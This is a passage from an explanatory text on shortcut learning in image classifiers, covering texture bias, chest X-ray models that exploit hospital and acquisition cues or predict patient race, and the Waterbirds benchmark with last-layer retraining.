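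They interpret this as evidence that the language model ultimately determines which cue is used. That seems reasonable and narrows down where to look, but it is not yet a mechanistic explanation, because they did not identify which parts of the language model suppress a cue or how.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar conflict test on smaller images. Standard encoders mostly followed texture, while encoders trained with language guidance followed shape much more often.

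### What "texture-biased" means

"Texture-biased" summarises a network's choices in one kind of test. When a standard ResNet-50's answer to a style-transfer picture matches either the shape or the texture, it matches the texture about four times out of five. The term is useful for describing the network's behaviour on those pictures, but it does not imply that the network would fail without texture. The same inference was also invalid for brightness in the two-weight network.

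Burgert and colleagues report finding no evidence that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the texture bias to the training data, and Hermann and colleagues had found more evidence for that view, so the two sides disagree less about whether the bias is inherent than the titles of their papers suggest.

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as any region whose statistics stay roughly the same from place to place, so a wall of bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and would call the outline of a bottle's neck local shape. A network that labels an image "bottle" because it has detected twenty bottle necks is therefore texture-biased by the first definition and reliant on local shape by the second. A more exact description of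 the cue, such as "contours about 30 pixels wide, wherever they appear", would avoid disagreement over the word and be easier to test.

The label also does not identify any process inside the network. One network could have a shape bias of 22% because it only adds up local details, as BagNet does. Another could have the same score because it computes the whole shape but its last layers give that information little weight. Retraining only the last layer might make the second network classify by shape, but not the first, which never computes the whole shape. Shape bias cannot distinguish these two cases, but measurements of activations, such as those by Hermann and colleagues, can help to do so.

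A higher shape bias is not a reliable sign of a better classifier. Burgert and colleagues cite studies in which training on stylised images made networks more robust independently of shape bias, and in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalised. Someone who needs a classifier to work in snow should therefore test it on snowy images rather than rely on its shape bias.

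### When texture is a legitimate cue

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. For some categories, texture is close to the intended feature. Burgert and colleagues found that classification of corn, guacamole, stone walls, spiders' webs and zebras depended unusually little on local shape. A stone wall can have almost any outline, and a person would also recognise guacamole mainly by its surface. In satellite images, a field of crops may have no characteristic shape.

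Whether fur is a shortcut for recognising cats depends on which pictures the network is meant to classify. A wildlife camera will rarely photograph a cat without fur, so a network that relies on fur could work well there. The same network might fail on drawings, statues and toys, and fur would be a shortcut if the designers wanted the network to recognise those too. Noise, rain and snow can also obscure fine texture while leaving the outline visible, which is a practical reason to prefer shape even when every animal in the pictures is real.

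Conflict tests are a poor guide to this decision because real photographs will not show a cat with elephant skin. A removal test is more relevant if it imitates a likely change, such as blur from a moving camera. Another likely change is a move to a different laboratory. The colour of stained tissue can carry diagnostic information, but staining varies between laboratories, so a network that learned one laboratory's colours may misclassify another's samples.

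## Chest X-rays: hospital, COVID-19 and patient race

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines, settings and patients. A classifier trained on chest X-rays can therefore learn to predict disease from signs of where an image came from. For pneumonia and COVID-19, researchers exposed this by testing classifiers on images from other hospitals. Networks that predict a patient's recorded race are harder to explain, because they stay accurate at other hospitals. Researchers have tested several suspected cues but have not found what these networks mainly rely on.

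### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They kept 3,807 X-rays from a group of Indiana hospitals as an external test set. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana images.

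They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
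| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but within each hospital it was hardly better than a network trained there alone. The improvement in the combined score came from comparisons between images from different hospitals.

A program that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would get an AUC of about 0.86. About 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without it, the program ranks about 74% of the pairs correctly because the first image is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the program gets half of these right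 by chance, which adds about 0.12 to the AUC. Zech and colleagues tested a ranking of this kind and got 0.861, higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

The pneumonia network could exploit this only if it could recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have removed every clue. When the researchers divided the network's last convolutional layer into a grid of 49 positions, an average of about 36 predicted NIH with at least 95% certainty. Each position also draws on the surrounding parts of the picture, so this count probably overstates how widely the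 clues are spread.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air looked white, an even cruder brightness cue than the one in the tank story. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

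### Making the hospital more or less informative

A network that can recognise a hospital might not use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
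|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When the hospital predicted pneumonia better, the network did better on new images from the training hospitals but tended to do worse on those from Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They did not trace any computation inside the network.

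The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The AUC of 0.641, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730. The size of the drop outside the training hospitals is also a poor guide for choosing a classifier. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, but still scored highest of the three in Indiana.

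### COVID-19 images from two sources

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. The positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, taken from a public collection compiled from figures in scientific papers and other websites. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. Because the two classes came from entirely separate sources, a network could label every image correctly just by recognising its source.

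The researchers also assembled a second dataset from images that a single team had published, all from the Valencia region of Spain. This shared origin made shortcuts seem much less likely, but the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and were collected over a different period.

They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the other, so collecting all the images in one region had not been enough to prevent shortcuts.

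DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the drop in performance. They tested whether large networks were especially prone to shortcuts, but an older, smaller network and a simple linear classifier had the same problem. They also tested whether the drop arose because the label meant different things in the two datasets. Authors tend to publish X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the drop remained.

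### Markers, shoulders and borders

The external test revealed a problem but did not identify which cues the networks used. To find candidate cues, DeGrave and colleagues computed heatmaps with expected gradients, a method that compares an image with many reference images and estimates how much each pixel's difference from them contributed to the output. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the picture and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm.

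As a second source of candidates, they trained two image-generating networks. One turned negative X-rays into images that resembled positive ones, and the other did the reverse. Two further networks were trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which in turn trained the generators to reproduce whatever distinguished the two groups. Converting an image to the other group and back also had to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes.

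The generators changed how cloudy the lungs looked, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. They also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. The COVID-19 classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite label, so the changes together included most of what the classifiers relied on. But the generators had learned how the two groups of images differed, and any one of those differences might not affect a classifier's output.

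To test a single cue, the researchers swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. The swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million. For the positive image, it lowered the log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

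In the positive images, the patients' shoulders tended to appear at the very top. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, the classifier's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Like the edits to the copyright tag, this change had a large effect in a single image, but that doesn't show how often such cues decide the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half the performance disappeared in the external test, and that some of the rest probably came from shortcuts common to both datasets. This is plausible, but the drop in performance doesn't directly measure reliance on shortcuts, because real signs can also be harder to recognise in images from different machines.

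### What a test at another hospital can establish

An external test can show that "it detects pneumonia" or "it detects COVID-19" no longer describes a classifier well at a particular new hospital. The test doesn't require understanding the network, and its result may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. Patients at the new hospital may be less ill, or its doctors may use a different standard for the label. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the program that produced the labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

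Good performance at the new hospital does not rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut may work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, in both their datasets. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both sites, a classifier could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

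Zech and colleagues describe a clearer case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A classifier that detected tubes might do well at every hospital, because doctors everywhere treat the condition in much the same way. But it would be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes. To expose this shortcut, a tester needs X-rays of untreated patients, which could even come from the original hospital.

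In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024), Haoran Zhang recommends that hospitals train models on their own data if they have enough. Local training avoids differences between hospitals, but it would not have removed the differences between departments at Mount Sinai.

DeGrave and colleagues go further and argue that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using a network on patients. Their work supports a weaker conclusion. The heatmaps and generated images only suggested cues the network might be using, as the heatmaps of horse photographs had done, and the evidence that it used them came from the edited X-rays.

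### Networks that predict recorded race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three large collections from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta. They define race as a social, political and legal construct rather than a biological category. Radiologists generally believe they cannot recognise a patient's race from an X-ray.

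The networks recognised Black patients with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out images from the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two collections. AUCs for Asian and White patients were similar on the training collection's held-out images but sometimes lower on the other collections, falling as low as 0.91. Other networks could distinguish Black from White patients using hand or neck X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms, though the AUC for mammograms was lower, at 0.81.

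The behavioural explanation "it predicts recorded race" therefore holds over a wide domain, at least for the groups and American hospitals in the study. The pneumonia networks had failed this kind of test. Gichoya and colleagues did not know which property of the image made the prediction possible, so they tested several candidates.

### Testing one candidate after another

Gichoya and colleagues tested some candidate properties by training a simple model to predict race from each one alone. They tested others by selecting or altering the images so that the property could no longer help predict race.

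| Candidate | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from this alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | Predict race from these alone | At most 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Predict race from all of these together | At most 0.65 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | Predict race from this alone | 0.50 |
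| Visible disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.95 |
| Bone density | Limit the brightest pixels | 0.96 (Boston), 0.95 (Stanford) |

The last two rows give the results for Black patients. The type of network used in those tests had an AUC of 0.94 on unaltered Boston images, so removing visible disease or the brightest pixels did not lower the AUC.

Gichoya and colleagues tested the role of bone density because studies have found higher average bone density in Black patients, and bone looks bright on an X-ray. They lowered every pixel above 60% of full brightness to 60%. On a scale from 0 to 255, pixels of 180 and 230 would both become 153, so a network could no longer compare their original brightness. But the outline of a rib against a darker lung would remain, and thin bone below the threshold would not change. They acknowledge that they could not check how much bone remained.

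They also equalised the distribution of diseases between racial groups in the training images. Their summary table lists an AUC of only 0.75 for this test, which fits poorly with the claim that disease hardly matters. The drop might also have come from fewer training images, since equalising groups usually means discarding some.

Next, they separated each image into its spatial frequencies. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. A low-pass filter keeps the broad, low-frequency waves that describe large areas such as the lungs, and a high-pass filter keeps the narrow, high-frequency waves that describe edges and fine grain. The researchers trained and tested new networks on the filtered images.

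The low-pass filter reduced performance sharply only when the images had become very blurred. With the high-pass filter, performance stayed high even when the team's radiologists could no longer recognise the images as X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, also reports AUCs for networks that saw only a narrow band of frequencies. These AUCs are for White patients in the Boston collection, where the AUC for complete images was about 0.93.

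| Frequencies kept (higher numbers mean finer detail) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| 125 to 150 | 0.75 |

No single band was necessary, and almost any band was enough for a good prediction. The same was true of regions of the image. When Banerjee and colleagues blacked out one of nine squares in each image, the AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square it was. Networks given only one square, enlarged to full size, had AUCs between 0.60 for the bottom centre and 0.88 for the top centre. When the images were shrunk to four by four pixels, the AUC was still 0.63.

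### Why the behaviour stayed unexplained

Testing candidates one at a time works well when a network depends on one cue, such as a copyright tag. It works badly when many weak cues point the same way. Suppose n independent cues each separate two groups by s standard deviations. A classifier that adds them up has an AUC of

Φ(s√(n/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With nine cues and s = 0.73, the AUC is 0.94. Any one of those cues alone gives 0.70, and removing any one of them lowers the total only to 0.93. Someone who removed each in turn would find that none of them mattered much, although together they explain everything.

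The information in the image squares overlapped even more than this. The three squares in the top row had AUCs of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.87. If their information had been independent, combining them would have given an AUC of about 0.98, higher than the network achieved with the whole picture.

Most of the tests also involved training a new network on the altered images. This shows whether the images still contain enough information to predict race, but not what the original network used. A network trained on complete X-rays might rely heavily on bone, while a new one trained without bright pixels learns something else. Finding out what the original network used requires altering the images without retraining, as Banerjee and colleagues did with the lungs. The AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.85 when the network saw only the area outside the lungs, and to 0.74 when it saw only the lungs.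 This suggests that the original network used both areas, although the AUC may also have fallen because X-rays with a piece missing are unlike anything in its training data.

A setting that applies to the whole image could produce evidence of race in every square and every frequency band, even if race is not visible in every part of the body. If a machine or its software increases contrast by 10%, all the differences between light and dark grow by 10%, in each square and at each frequency. A high-pass filter, like the Laplacian in the tank story, removes average brightness but not contrast. Filtering and cropping therefore can't rule out contrast as a cue unless the researchers rescale the images afterwards.

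Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the structure of each image and kept only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. These counts still contained information about race. This is consistent with the result of 0.50 for average tissue brightness, since two images can have the same average and very different distributions. But a difference in the counts could come from the patient or the machine, because both affect the shades of grey.

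### Contrast window and field of view

X-ray detectors record more shades of grey than a person can distinguish. As *WindowNet* (2023) explains, software therefore stretches a limited range of values, called the window, over the whole range from black to white. The window has a centre L and a width W. On a display with 256 shades, a recorded value p becomes

255 × (p − L + W/2) / W,

with anything below 0 shown as black and anything above 255 as white. If L is 2,000, a recorded value of 2,300 appears as 166 with a width of 2,000, and as 204 with a width of 1,000. The patient and the exposure are the same in both cases. Public collections often contain images that somebody has already processed in this way, so a network can learn from the choice of window without any record of it.

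The field of view is the area the picture covers. A wider field makes the chest appear smaller and shows more of the neck, arms or empty background. Like the contrast window, the field of view can vary with the machine, the technician and the size of the patient.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take and process the images influence networks that predict race. These settings are the best candidate so far for part of the missing explanation. Gichoya and colleagues inferred from good external results that their networks did not rely on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays. Lotter's finding weakens that inference, because if settings vary with race in a similar way at several American hospitals, they would remain useful in an external test, like the chest tubes.

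Image settings can influence a network's prediction without accounting for much of its accuracy. A change of window might move many patients' scores without changing their order much, and the AUC depends only on the order. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still predicted race well when all the training images came from the same equipment or the same hospital, so differences between machines can't be the whole explanation. But technicians and software can still choose different windows and fields of view on one machine. Measuring how much the settings contribute to the accuracy would require giving every image the same settings, retraining the network, and seeing how far the AUC fell towards 0.5. The current evidence supports the claim that settings contribute, but not that they explain an AUC of 0.98.

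Lotter also found that calibrating for these differences reduced a bias in diagnosis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), defines underdiagnosis as falsely reporting that a patient is healthy, which can leave them untreated. Gichoya and colleagues say that models like those it studied would wrongly classify more Black and female patients as healthy. Lotter's result suggests that developers can reduce the harm without fully explaining how networks predict race.

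Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect diseases, froze it and trained only a new last layer to predict race, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The frozen part therefore contained information about race, but this does not show that the network used race for diagnosis, because its original last layer may not have used that information. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) examines this problem for disease detection.

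For comparison, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. Further tests suggested that the networks were predicting race through known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. In this case, an external test and a short list of candidate confounders were enough to support a plausible shortcut explanation.

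### Checking images before training

Researchers can check a dataset for contrast and sharpness shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one such property. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative COVID-19 images, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the property is available as a shortcut. The study found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

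One of those three was the Spanish collection that DeGrave and colleagues used for their positive images. They combined it with negative images from a different collection and found strong shortcuts. A result that shows no shortcuts therefore applies only to the combination of images and the properties tested.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents AutoQC, a free set of tools meant to make such checks routine. The tools standardise X-rays, summarise a dataset and select images for a person to review. According to the paper, shortcut learning is a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found hardly any COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. The paper also warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. In the experiments by Zech and colleagues, adding images from a second hospital with a different rate of pneumonia gave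 the network a new shortcut.

Two studies from 2026 take similar precautions while developing diagnostic models. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) uses chest CT scans to find patients whose hearts pump abnormally. It compares the average tube voltage, tube current and slice thickness between patients with and without the condition, at two hospitals and within groups defined by traits such as sex, age and race. This directly tests whether scanner settings could reveal the diagnosis. But comparing averages can miss a cue in a combination of settings, and in a large dataset a statistically significant difference may be too small to help a network.

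*Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography* (2026) set a standard contrast window and converted X-rays from different sources to a common file format. Some of the images were ordinary picture files with the original processing already applied. Converting the format cannot undo an earlier contrast window, because every value outside that window has already become black or white.

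## Birds and backgrounds: a feature learned but not used

A classifier that mistakes a duck in a forest for a woodland bird might have learned nothing about ducks, or it might have learned what ducks look like but still relied on the background. Researchers have studied the difference with Waterbirds, an artificial collection of bird pictures in which they control how often the background matches the bird. Networks trained on it usually contain plenty of information about the birds, and replacing only the last layer corrects most of their mistakes, although the last layer is not the only source of the problem.

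### The Waterbirds pictures

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) or water (ocean or lake). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". In the training pictures, 95% of the birds in each class had the matching background.

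| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%. In the test pictures, half of each kind of bird are on land and half on water, so the same program would score 50%.

### Worst-group accuracy

Each combination of bird and background is a group. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

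worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (right answers in g / pictures in g).

Overall accuracy can hide very poor accuracy on one group. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of pictures right when the background matches the bird and 60% right when it doesn't. If 95% of pictures match, as in the training set, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. The 60% is itself an average over 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. If the classifier gets 65% of those landbirds right, it gets only about 44% of those waterbirds right.

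Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised many of the exceptions. When the researchers stopped after one pass through the training pictures, average test accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, so "it detects water" was quite a good description of the network at that stage.

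### Two explanations of the same mistakes

The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers from the earlier layers, called features. With two categories, its calculation amounts to one weighted sum,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b,

where the h's are the features, the w's are learned weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "waterbird".

The earlier layers might have discarded the bird, leaving features that describe only the scenery. No choice of weights on those features could then make the network recognise birds. Alternatively, the features might describe both the bird and the scenery, but the weights give the scenery too much influence. In that case, changing the weights would be enough to correct the network.

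The fully trained network's worst-group accuracy of 60% is some evidence that it represented the bird, because a network that used only the background would get nearly every mismatched test picture wrong. That figure doesn't measure how much information about birds the features contain, but researchers can measure this by keeping the earlier layers fixed and learning new weights for the last layer.

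### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the biased pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take an equal number of pictures from each group, about 500 in all, from a set kept out of training.
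4. Run these pictures through the frozen layers, record the features, and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
5. Fit a new last layer to them, with a penalty on large weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
6. Repeat with ten random selections of pictures and average the resulting weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy at the training proportions fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue when it matches the bird 95% of the time.

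Worst-group accuracy varied much more among the original networks than among the repaired ones. Across eight training set-ups, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the repair and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without any mismatched pictures. Those networks had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%, and a new last layer raised it to 89.9%.

The features therefore contained nearly all the information needed to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and a weighted sum could extract it. So the earlier layers had not discarded it.

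### How strongly each cue counted

A new last layer can use information that the old one didn't use, so retraining doesn't show what the original network used. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues ran a removal test on the original networks, replacing the scenery with plain grey without changing the weights.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with scenery | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
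|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Using its original last layer, the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. It therefore used the bird, although a conflicting background sometimes outweighed it, so describing the bird as "learned but not used" is an overstatement.

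Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-weight network combined brightness and shape in much the same way.

This allows a rough estimate of their strength, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every kind of picture. An accuracy of 93.7% on grey puts the average score 1.53 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An accuracy of 73.8% against a conflicting background puts it at 0.64, so the background subtracts about 0.89. A matching background would add 0.89, for a total of 2.42 and an accuracy of 99.2%. Overall accuracy at the training proportions would be 98.0%, close to the 98.1% of the similar network above.

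On this estimate, the bird counted for more than the background (1.53 against 0.89). When the background always matched the bird in training, the same calculation gives 1.55 for the bird and 1.85 for the background. The 240 mismatched images in the original training set were apparently enough to make the bird count for more.

The last row of the table shows that worst-group accuracy can be low even without a shortcut. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds cannot have learned that ducks go with water, yet its worst-group accuracy with scenery is 75.2%, about the same as the biased network's. Unfamiliar scenery can cause errors by itself. Better evidence for a shortcut is that the same kind of network reaches 91.9% after training on balanced pictures with scenery.

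The background is not always the cue networks rely on most. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task by training networks to name the background, with the bird as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full pictures and 93.1% on pictures with the birds removed.

### Readable features that the network never learned

Last-layer retraining can also lead us to overestimate how much a network learned about birds from the biased training. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and, without the biased training on Waterbirds, fitted a new last layer to the balanced pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. So most of the information about birds was already in the network before any training on Waterbirds, which is unsurprising, since ImageNet has dozens of bird categories.

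A network trained on Waterbirds alone, without ImageNet, had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and retraining its last layer raised this only to 53.9%. It is much closer to the truth to say that this network never properly learned to represent the bird. Waterbirds may be too small to learn from. On a far larger collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, retraining the last layer of a network without ImageNet training raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

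Another experiment tested whether a feature that can be read out of a network must have been learned. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, such as a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The label depended on the bottom half, but in the most extreme training set the top half always matched the label. Networks trained on that set classified pictures entirely by the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. With a new last layer, however, the networks for the 7s and 9s reached 99%.

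As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a last layer to classify the bottom halves. These networks could not have learned features from the bottom halves, but accuracy was still 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 evidently also help distinguish a coat from a dress.

The 99% for digits clearly exceeds the control, so it is good evidence of learning. For clothes and vehicles, the networks trained on both halves did only about as well as the control, so being able to read the harder cue from their features is no evidence that they had learned it. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke the match, the networks beat the control on all three tasks.

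### Where in the network the shortcut arises

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) built hybrid networks to measure how much different layers contribute to a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks, with the last layer as the sixth. They trained one network on clean pictures, whose backgrounds were random, and a second alongside it on skewed pictures, whose backgrounds matched the bird 127 times out of 128. After every training step, they overwrote some of the second network's blocks with those of the first, so the remaining blocks learned from skewed pictures while adapting to blocks trained on clean ones. Swapping the two networks' roles gave hybrids with early blocks trained on skewed pictures and later blocks trained on clean ones.

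The shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report imply the following error rates on clean test pictures for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The two middle figures are calculated from those shares.

| First five blocks | Last layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.1% |
| Clean | Skewed | about 2.2% |
| Skewed | Clean | about 7.4% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise such comparisons in two measures. For the first five blocks they are:

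encoding = error(all skewed) − error(first five clean, last skewed) = 18.2 − 2.2 = 16.0 points

forgetting = error(first five skewed, last clean) − error(all clean) = 7.4 − 2.1 = 5.3 points.

Encoding measures how much these blocks make the shortcut available to the last layer. Forgetting measures the damage that remains when the last layer is trained on clean pictures. The total increase in error is 16.1 points, so the first five blocks account for nearly all of the encoding but only a third of the forgetting. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the other two thirds to the last layer. Across four architectures on Waterbirds, the last layer accounted for 67% to 80% of the forgetting and less than 1% of the encoding.

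They conclude that early layers mostly encode the shortcut and later layers mostly forget the intended features. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for what happens in the last layer, because their measure compares error rates and doesn't check whether information about the bird has disappeared. If a clean last layer can recover the right answer from skewed features, the information was still in those features and the skewed last layer gave it too little weight.

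This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' account of the repair, since a last layer trained on clean pictures removes about two thirds of the extra error. But a third remains, mostly from the block just before the last layer. And when the earlier blocks were clean, training the last layer on skewed pictures did almost no harm. Kirichenko and colleagues place the problem in the weights rather than the features, but on this evidence the weights do serious harm only when biased training has already shaped the features.

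The order of the repair also matters. When Tsoy and Konstantinov started with a clean last layer and trained the earlier blocks on skewed pictures, those blocks still learned the shortcut, and only 1.4% of the extra error was prevented.

Where a network encodes a shortcut also depends on what the shortcut is. About 60% of the encoding of gender in the celebrity photographs happened in the block just before the last layer, while most of the encoding of a digit blended into the corner of small pictures happened earlier. The dataset and the architecture together explained more than four fifths of the variation in where networks encoded the shortcut, so a result about birds may not carry over to another cue.

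The last layer explains much less in the case of texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised ImageNet pictures, and its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%, so retraining only the last layer achieved about a fifth of that increase. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

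### What a repair needs to know

Last-layer retraining works well on Waterbirds partly because the dataset's creators knew the cue and could supply balanced images. Delzer and Bender compared it with four other correction methods on artificial and real images under harder conditions, with few training images, a very strong shortcut, and the same shortcut in the images used to choose between models. In one task, a network had to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces when the boldness of a watermark was correlated with the correct answer.

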